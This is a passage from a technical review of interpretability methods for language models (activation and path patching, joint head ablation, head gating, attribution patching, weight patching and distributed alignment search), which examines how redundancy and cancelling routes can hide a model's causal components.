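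The study also lists a follow-up control run with an unrelated token appended. Without this control, we can't tell whether the model rejects a wrong answer or just adapts to whatever token came last.

However, the method as described should not be able to produce a null result. The two runs differ only in their last token, and earlier positions in these models can't attend to later ones. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token, the later layers compute what they computed in the right-answer run, so recovery should be 1 at every layer. StableLM-2, which the study excluded, came close to this pattern, although its average of 1.38 on control questions is too high for a correct patch. The near-zero recovery in LLaMA-2 probably means the patch missed the last token or didn't take effect. Patching the whole stream at several consecutive layers, as the study proposes, wouldn't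 help, because each overwrite at the last token replaces the one before. Patching the outputs of groups of heads or MLP layers would be more informative, since the rest of the stream would keep its wrong-answer values.

The other null result is more convincing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where a model stores the rhyme for the next line of a couplet. They gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". Simple classifiers trained on the activations could predict the coming rhyme word from the newline token, especially in larger models. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a line ending in "fear" and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching every layer at once, averaged over five pairs of prompts.

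| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the last word worked in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters and in Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models with at least 1 billion. Patching the newline worked only in Gemma-3 27B. Because Ma and Rui patched all the layers together, the other models' null results can't be due to choosing the wrong layer. The success at the last word shows that the procedure can detect an effect. The other models store the rhyme at the newline but read it from the last word.

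In Gemma-3 27B, by contrast, patching the last word stops switching the rhyme around layer 30, and patching the newline starts to work, with a success rate that reaches 63% at layer 33. Replacing the newline output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui therefore ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and patched the top heads together. Patching one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but patching five switched the rhyme 46% of the time. Transferring only what those five heads read from the last word switched it 57% of the time, close to the 63% for the whole residual stream. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Five heads therefore account for most of the effect, although a sweep of single heads would have suggested a diffuse cause.

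### Searching without testing every set

Ma and Rui could use attention to choose candidates because they knew which word the heads had to read. Without such a clue, there are many more sets to test, and their number grows quickly with set size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 11 billion sets of six. At the speed that Gong and colleagues reported for their knockouts, testing all the pairs would take a few minutes, all the triples about three hours, and all the sets of six about seven years. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and testing all 178 million triples would take about a year.

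| Method | Cost for 144 heads | Sets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of three adjacent layers | 10 runs | neighbors only |
| Greedy search up to six heads | 849 runs | the best set so far plus one more head |
| One pruning pass | 144 runs | the current set minus one head |
| Learned gates | one training process | all heads adjusted together |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | about 144,000 runs | the sets that arise as heads are removed in each order |

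**Windows.** In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues patched windows of ten adjacent MLP layers to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, then restored the clean outputs of one window at a time. Restoring layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token, had the largest effect. Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak effect of a window can exceed the sum of the effects of its layers patched separately. Windows can therefore make a fact look more localized than single-layer patches would. The extra effect may be a real interaction between layers, but it doesn't show that any one of them is important. Windows also miss causes spread across distant layers.

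**Greedy search.** A greedy search first picks the head with the largest effect, then the head that adds most to it, and so on. Choosing six of 144 heads takes 144 + 143 + 142 + 141 + 140 + 139 = 849 runs. The search works poorly if no head has an effect by itself. For example, if a behavior needs any two of three heads, the first choice is arbitrary. The next step reveals the other two heads only if the first choice happens to be one of the three.

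Pruning, which ACDC applies to connections, avoids this problem by starting from the intact model. Once it has removed one of the three heads, removing either of the other two has an effect, so it keeps a working pair but misses the third head. Pruning can also miss diffuse causes. If each of a hundred components adds 0.03 logits and the cutoff is 0.05 per step, pruning removes them all, although together they contribute 3 logits.

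Researchers can also rank heads by how strongly they show a known attention pattern, then ablate more and more of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this for induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In Pythia 1B, ablating the three most selective heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and ablating six lowered it to 0.05%. In OLMo 1B, ablating two heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%. The joint cause in each model is a small set of heads, but both models failed almost every test item even before ablation.

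### Learning which heads to keep

Another way to avoid a full search is to adjust all the heads at once. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the head and 1 leaves it intact. Gradient descent then finds the gates that let the model best predict the text of a task, without changing the model's weights. This takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

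A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps or that it makes no difference. To distinguish the two, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure toward 1 and once toward 0. A head helps if its gate is high in both fits, and interferes if its gate is low in both. If the gate is high in the first fit and low in the second, the head is irrelevant in that solution.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the range across models.

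| Task | Heads that help in every fit | Heads that help in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1–2% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each enough for a task. This would explain many null results, since noising a head in one set leaves the other sets intact. It also means a head can look irrelevant in one fit and essential in another.

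Some of the variation could come from the fitting process instead of the model. A more direct test of redundancy would be to delete one set of heads and check whether another still works, as Punzo and colleagues did with their circuit for living agents. The gates also leave the MLP layers untouched, so each set is enough only with those layers intact.

### Averaging over many sets

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, gives each component one score that takes all possible sets of components into account. To calculate it, we remove the components one at a time, record how much the output drops at each removal, and average each component's drops over all possible orders. We can estimate it from a thousand random orders, which takes about 144,000 runs for 144 heads.

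This average detects causes that patching in both directions misses. If a behavior needs any two of three heads, it disappears when the second head is removed. Each head is second in a third of all orders, so each scores 1/3. In the earlier example of cancelling routes, where component D cancels component C, removing C first changes nothing, but removing it after D lowers the output by 2. C therefore scores +1, and D scores −1 by the same reasoning.

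But the average doesn't show how the components work together. Two heads get 1/2 each if either is enough, if both are required, or if one is a silent backup for the other. Someone trying to disable the behavior needs to know which case applies, because removing one head works only when both are required. Most of the sets in the average are also far from normal operation, with half of the heads missing on average, so a high score may reflect what a head does in a badly damaged model.

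### Requiring every subset to work

Heads may also be the wrong units to patch. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network learns to predict which of these pieces matter at each token. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, so patching one head at a time would affect only part of a piece.

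Many methods check only that the model still works when all the supposedly unimportant parts are removed together. Bushnaq and colleagues require the model's output to stay the same when any combination of those parts is removed. Suppose two parts push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the output, so both are important under the stricter test.

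But the rule does not reveal redundancy. If either of two pieces is enough to produce the behavior, marking one as important satisfies the rule, because every subset containing that piece works. The other counts as unimportant even though it would also be enough on its own. A short list of important pieces is therefore no evidence that a behavior lacks a backup.

Nobody can test every subset, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues remove random combinations of unimportant pieces, along with combinations that an optimizer selects to do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. Random removals raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. When an optimizer chose the removals, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after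 20 optimization steps and 40.2 after 320, where 0 means identical predictions. They don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but these results show that some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal.

### When a joint effect misleads

Ablating components together can reveal a large effect that single ablations miss. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and looked for components whose weights had large gradients but whose removal did little harm. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them lowered it by 43.8 points. In one network, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them all reduced it from 73% to 0%.

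Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the whole group with its average member. With three or four such heads per network, the individual effects would add up to about 11 points, so the joint effect is closer to four times the sum. Ye also doesn't compare these groups with random groups of the same size. Each network has only 20 components, so taking out any four would remove a fifth of the network.

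Noising a larger set of sites doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the logit difference fell by 4.75 when they noised the 26 heads of GPT-2's name circuit, but by only 3.68 when they noised all 144 heads. Noising the smaller set did more damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

This happens because only attention carries information between positions in a transformer. Once all 144 heads have their corrupted values, the last position computes what it would have computed on the corrupted prompt. Neither original name appears in that prompt, so the model should have little preference between them. The drop of 3.68 is therefore roughly the whole original preference, while the drop of 4.75 from noising only the circuit leaves the model preferring the wrong name by about 1 logit. The 118 heads outside the circuit cause this reversal. Noising them lowers the logit difference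 by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised. The size of the drop is thus a poor measure of how completely a set of heads accounts for a behavior.

It is also hard to find a good control for a very large set. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped heads by how they are connected and tested whether the groups support induction. In Pythia-2.8B, one group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. It included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a control group with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it. Ablating that control removed 90.5% of the induction effect. This result can't show that the original group is special, because a set of almost half the model's heads is likely to include the heads a behavior depends on.

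### Small circuits that aren't specific

A small set of components may still be necessary for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, the name task and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

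They measured consistency as the share of each example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated the analysis with single neurons as the units and estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG / RelP | Extra damage from losing own circuit, EAP-IG / RelP |
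|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 89% / 78% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 4% / 5% | 29 / 27 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers recur across examples of the same task, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. These circuits still pass the usual test for most tasks, since removing them does more damage than removing random sets of the same size and composition. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few neurons recur across its examples.

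The circuits overlap mainly because they share MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Setting a whole MLP layer to zero removes everything it does, so damage to other tasks is unsurprising. Replacing activations with averages led to the same conclusions, but patching from a closely matched prompt would disrupt the model less and might reveal more specific effects. Some specificity is possible even with these units. Ablating the components in the addition circuit that weren't also in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

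The circuit found also depends on the method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

A random control can also change how we interpret a successful intervention. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. Updating only 800 weight matrices from the arithmetic circuit worked better than updating the whole model, but updating 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP weights worked about as well. The benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights. This doesn't show that the circuit was misidentified in the original model, because circuits change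 during training. Updating the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked much better than updating the original one.

### What would count as a compact joint cause

A compact joint cause should be a small fraction of the model, and patching it should change the behavior much more than patching random sets with the same number and types of components in similar layers. If a search tried thousands of sets, its best result should be compared with the best result of an equally long search among random sets, because the best of thousands will beat an average random set by luck alone.

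The effect should also hold on prompts that weren't used to select the sites, and the model's other abilities should change little. Where redundancy is possible, researchers should both noise and denoise the set.

The five heads in Gemma-3 27B satisfy several of these conditions. The set is small, intervening on random sets of heads had no effect, and Ma and Rui chose the heads by attention instead of searching for the largest effect. But the evidence comes from just five pairs of prompts, and the experiment measured only whether the rhyme changed.

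Nam and colleagues tested more directly whether gates work on new tasks and whether they have side effects, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They gave the model simple word tasks in two formats, with either ten examples or a written instruction. They trained gates on five tasks to disable one format while preserving the other, then tested them on a sixth. When the task was turning singular words into plurals, the gates meant to disable instructions reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. The gates meant to disable examples were much less selective. They reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples, and from 98% to 21% with instructions.

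## Path patching: testing connections instead of components

If a component affects the output through two routes that cancel, noising the component has no net effect because it changes both routes at once. Path patching separates the routes by changing only what the component sends to one chosen receiver.

### Four runs of the model

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to map GPT-2's circuit for the name task. To test the connection from a sender head to a receiver, they run the model four times:

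1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output. Freeze all other heads at their saved clean outputs, but recompute the MLP layers and the normalization. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the value saved in step 3, and recompute everything after it.

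The effect of the connection is the change in the logit difference between the ordinary clean run and the fourth run.

The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The head compares a query from the position it writes to with a key from each position it can read. It attends more to positions whose keys match the query better, and copies a value from each position in proportion to that attention. A researcher can choose the query or key as the receiver to test whether the sender changes where the head attends, or the value to test whether the sender changes what it copies.

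If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the output. Ordinary noising recomputes all later components, so it measures the total effect. The two differ greatly for the steering head L8H6, which acts through the queries of the name movers. Noising L8H6 lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, but it isn't among the five heads for which Wang and colleagues found a large direct effect.

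Researchers can also freeze attention weights instead of whole heads. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a whole residual-stream state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so about 10% of the effect depended on changes in where the heads attended.

### Two routes that cancel

In the earlier example of cancelling routes, now with smaller numbers, head C adds 1 logit directly, a later head D reads C's output and subtracts 1, and the rest of the model contributes 3. In the corrupted run, C writes nothing.

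| Which receivers get C's corrupted output | C's direct contribution | D's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| All of them (ordinary noising) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the final residual stream | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Only head D | +1 | 0 | 4 |

Patching the two routes separately changes the output by −1 and +1.

This works because D is an attention head, and Wang and colleagues freeze attention heads in the third run. If D were an MLP layer, their procedure would recompute it and measure both routes together as one direct path. The two effects would cancel again, so a researcher who suspects such cancellation has to freeze the MLP layers too.

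GPT-2 has opposing routes of this kind. Two of the heads that detect the repeated name, L0H1 and L3H0, help the right answer through the steering heads' values but work against it through those heads' keys. Wang and colleagues found that the values matter more, so the two effects only partly cancel.

### Testing a set of paths together

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

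output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. If we give each appearance its own label, we can set them separately:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that only certain paths matter, the researcher gives those paths the clean input and all the others the corrupted one. If the claim is right, the output stays the same as on the clean input. Each added layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, even ignoring individual heads and token positions. That is too many to test one by one, so researchers have to start from a hypothesis about which paths matter.

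Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In this explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. They measured how well different sets of paths preserved the model's loss on ordinary text. A score of 0% means the paths do no better than removing the two induction heads' contribution, and 100% means they reproduce the original loss on every example.

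| Paths given the clean input | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Those in the standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also routes through other first-layer heads at the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also routes from up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat any earlier token | 73.5% |

The standard explanation includes the right heads but omits most of the routes by which information reaches them. Each omitted route carries less information than the included ones, but together the omitted routes account for much of what the heads do.

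### When either route is enough

Path patching doesn't solve the problem of two parallel routes that are each sufficient. Corrupting one connection into an OR gate leaves the other signal in place, so the output stays the same, just as it does when noising a whole head. Freezing helps when a backup head is silent in the clean run, but it doesn't help here because both heads are already active in that run.

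Tests of whole hypotheses can miss the same redundancy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behavior that depends on a majority vote of five identical components. Any three determine the result, so a hypothesis that includes only three of their paths explains 100% of the behavior. By default the researchers would prefer this hypothesis to one that includes all five, because it is smaller. They therefore treat a high score as evidence that the listed paths are sufficient, not that the list is complete. Paths that cancel each other can also be left out of the explanation, since corrupting them together changes nothing.

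According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), automated searches such as ACDC usually apply path patching to one connection at a time. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between its heads and MLP layers, according to *MechRL* (2026). Testing every pair of connections would take about 512 million interventions.

### Gradient estimates

Even single tests are too expensive in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron sites on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, or how fast the output changes as each activation changes:

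estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at this rate over the whole patch. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate misses important components.

The gradient approximation can fail when attention is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, even though replacing the whole query could move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* improves on this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

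Gradients can also miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4, for a total of +1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −5, a 25% error, the estimated total is 0. Of the three most serious misses that AtP\* corrected in one experiment, two were neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77.

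AtP\* reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time, then averaging the sizes of the estimates. In the example of heads C and D, zeroing the gradient at D's layer would expose C's direct effect and give C a positive score. However, Kramár and colleagues check high-scoring components with ordinary activation patching. That check would find that C has zero effect, so they would discard C as a false positive.

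They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put an upper limit on any effect they missed. This check assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive, so it does little to rule out redundant causes.

Later methods mostly make the estimates more accurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients that follow rules specific to each type of layer. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, this raised the estimates' correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

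Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the later layers respond to a patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the main error term is ½δᵀHδ. They add this term to the estimate, either once or in several small steps along the patch. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

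| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on the name task if the steps are small enough, but it hardly improves the estimates for factual recall. In GPT-2, it raised head L4H11 from 27th place to 12th, closer to its rank of 7th under activation patching.

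*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) patches a small sample exactly and uses the errors found there to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% on single prompts and by 75% to 79% for effects averaged over many factual prompts.

All three methods estimate the effect of patching one component at a time. If noising either of two redundant heads alone has no effect, even a perfect estimate is zero for both. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that patching components jointly adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for each pair of components i and j, but they don't compute these terms.

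*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate a joint effect. It studies redundancy inside a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that both have a value of 1, while a third token has a value of 0. If we block attention to the first token, the head shifts its attention to the second and its output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we block both. The paper proves that the gradient also vanishes when the attended tokens contribute equally. It reports this pattern in every input tested, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

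Their method, GIM, spreads attention more evenly during the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. On a benchmark of how well circuits preserve a model's performance, it scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for EAP and 1.56 for an improved version. On the benchmark's other measure, it did about as well as the improved version. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. It also addresses redundancy only in particular operations, so it wouldn't generally reveal two separate heads that are each sufficient.

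### A circuit of 38 heads

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used path patching to study how models track objects that change places. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then R and S swap contents. The task is to identify what is in Box R after the swap.

The researchers worked backward from the answer in five stages. At each stage, they tested every head as a sender and kept those whose corruption most reduced the probability of the right object. They then removed heads that contributed less than 1%. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 38 of 672 heads. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the model chose the right object on 89% of new prompts. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among the three objects.

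Oh and Demberg also tested what one group of heads in the circuit does. They replaced only its attention pattern with the pattern from a prompt that required attending to a different box. This raised the logit of the object in that box by 6.79. In a control where the location stayed the same but the objects differed, the new object's logit rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select the location and don't carry the object.

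The search is biased toward a small set of heads. Its five stages keep 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads regardless of the other heads' effects, so it can return at most 145. The 1% cutoff then removes heads with small effects, even if many of them together matter. The search also considers only attention heads, so the 38 heads are nearly sufficient with the MLP layers still in place. An accuracy of 89% doesn't show that the model needs these particular heads.

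A sufficient set of heads was harder to find in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a similar study that used path patching in Gemma-2-2B to find circuits for objects in a box's initial description and for objects put there later. The first 33 heads found for the later objects didn't reproduce the model's behavior well enough, so the researchers added heads until the circuit reached 90% of the model's accuracy, which took 41 heads. The circuit for the initially described objects did better than the full model, probably because it left out heads that suppress the answer.

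The choice of task also makes a compact circuit more likely. Oh and Demberg used a fixed template with one-word answers that the model always got right. Wang and colleagues chose the name task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, used artificial problems with single letters as premises and found that about 3% of heads specialize in steps of deductive reasoning. Removing those heads reduced performance greatly on two established logic benchmarks but only slightly on general knowledge, so their circuit extends beyond the artificial problems.

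Selection can make compact causes look much more common than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 behaviors have a compact cause, and researchers study 24 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70. Then 24 of the 31 behaviors they study, or 77%, have a compact cause, compared with 30% of all behaviors. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real proportions, and we can't infer them from a list of successful circuit studies.

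Kramár and colleagues worried that their carefully matched prompts were a best case for gradient estimates, so they also tested the estimates on an arbitrary pair of text excerpts. The estimates were only somewhat less effective. This suggests that they can still help find the largest effects when prompts aren't carefully matched, but it doesn't show how many components a typical behavior depends on.

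### Where a signal is produced

Path patching traces how a signal travels through a model, but a component on the route may only pass along what it received. *Weight Patching* tries to find where the signal originates by comparing an instruction-tuned model with its base model. The researchers copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt, and measure how far the residual stream moves toward a direction associated with following the instruction. Copying the weights imports only what training changed in that component, whereas patching its activation would also import what it received from the tuned model's earlier layers.

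They tested this on an instruction to write in capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This suggests that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

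The early neurons also act collectively. Ablating a fairly small set of them made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior. Testing these neurons one at a time could therefore miss the source and find only the heads that depend on it. The effects of later neurons, which turn the signal into output, added up more evenly.

Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days in Llama-2-13B, while a gradient estimate took 6 seconds and 28 seconds, respectively. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

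These results cover six types of instruction. The researchers left out the other types in their benchmark because the directions they extracted for those were too weak to use, which again selects for behaviors that are easier to localize. Weight patching also finds only what differs between the two models. If the behavior needs a neuron that training left unchanged from the base model, copying that neuron's weights has no effect.

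## Patching directions that many components share

*Weight Patching* scored components by how far each one moved the residual stream toward a direction. Researchers can also patch the direction itself. This helps when many components each write a little along it, because a later component that reads that one direction responds only to the total along it.

### A hundred heads and one direction

In the earlier example, a hundred components add 0.03 logits each. Suppose they are heads that each write 0.1 along a direction v in the clean run and nothing along it in the corrupted run, and that a later neuron adds 0.3 logits for each of the 10 units they write together. If the measured effect of a patch varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the effect of noising one head. We would need about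 1,100 prompts before one head's effect was twice the standard error.

Patching the direction takes a single intervention. Let h be the stream in the run we are changing and h_donor the stream in the other run. If v has length 1, the patched stream is

h + (v · h_donor − v · h) v

This replaces the stream's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In the example, it lowers the total from 10 to 0 and the logit difference from 3 to 0.

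The patch has to come after all the heads have written. If we patch after only 60 have written, the other 40 still add 4 units, and the logit difference is still 1.2. Patching a direction can also overcome redundancy. If either of two heads is enough on its own and both write along v, the patch removes both signals at once. But it doesn't remove a second signal written along another direction, and a backup head in a later layer can write the signal again.

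### Finding the direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over prompts that produce the behavior, average them over prompts that don't, and subtract. Researchers have used these difference-of-means directions to control refusal, among other behaviors. Instead of copying a value from another run, they often add a multiple of the direction to the stream, which is called steering. It is unrelated to the steering heads in GPT-2's name circuit.

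Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns what to swap, called distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable the network might compute, such as which of two names comes first, and work out the right answer if only that variable changed.
2. Rotate the activations with a matrix R, replace the first k coordinates with those from a donor input, and rotate back.
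3. Compare the network's output with the expected answer and improve R by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed.

In practice, only the k vectors that define the swapped coordinates have to be learned, and the benchmark *MIB* (2025) learns only those. The researcher chooses k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn k too.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

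- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above 0

On the input (0, 1), the score is −1.2. Changing x₁ to 1 should make the output "true". But copying only h₁ from a run on (1, 1) gives −0.26, and copying only h₂ gives −0.86, so the answer stays "false" either way. Copying the direction that holds x₁ gives +0.08, which is "true".

They also trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. DAS found one group of directions for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Swapping the values along these directions between inputs gave the expected answer every time, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

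DAS can also find directions that are not part of a learned mechanism. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks. In small networks it did no better than chance (50%), but accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. With enough random dimensions, the search finds some that control the output. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of a learned mechanism when the search space is large.

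### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports such a case in a trained model. In GPT-2 small's name task, the steering heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little.

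The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A result above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
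|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, minus the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, minus the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all 3,072 neurons slightly helped the model, while replacing one direction among them removed almost half of its preference for the right name.

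A network with three units shows how this can happen. Each unit is a linear function of the input x. Let h₁ and h₂ stand for an MLP layer, and s for the residual stream that bypasses it:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, s = x, output = 2h₂ + s

The network copies its input to its output through s. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. We now take an input of 1 and patch from a run where the input is 5.

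| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both MLP units | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch has to raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 while leaving h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The patch uses variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which never varies on its own. The output is exactly what we would expect if the MLP carried the signal. Patching the whole layer doesn't produce this result, because it gives each unit its actual value from the donor run, where h₂ is also 0.

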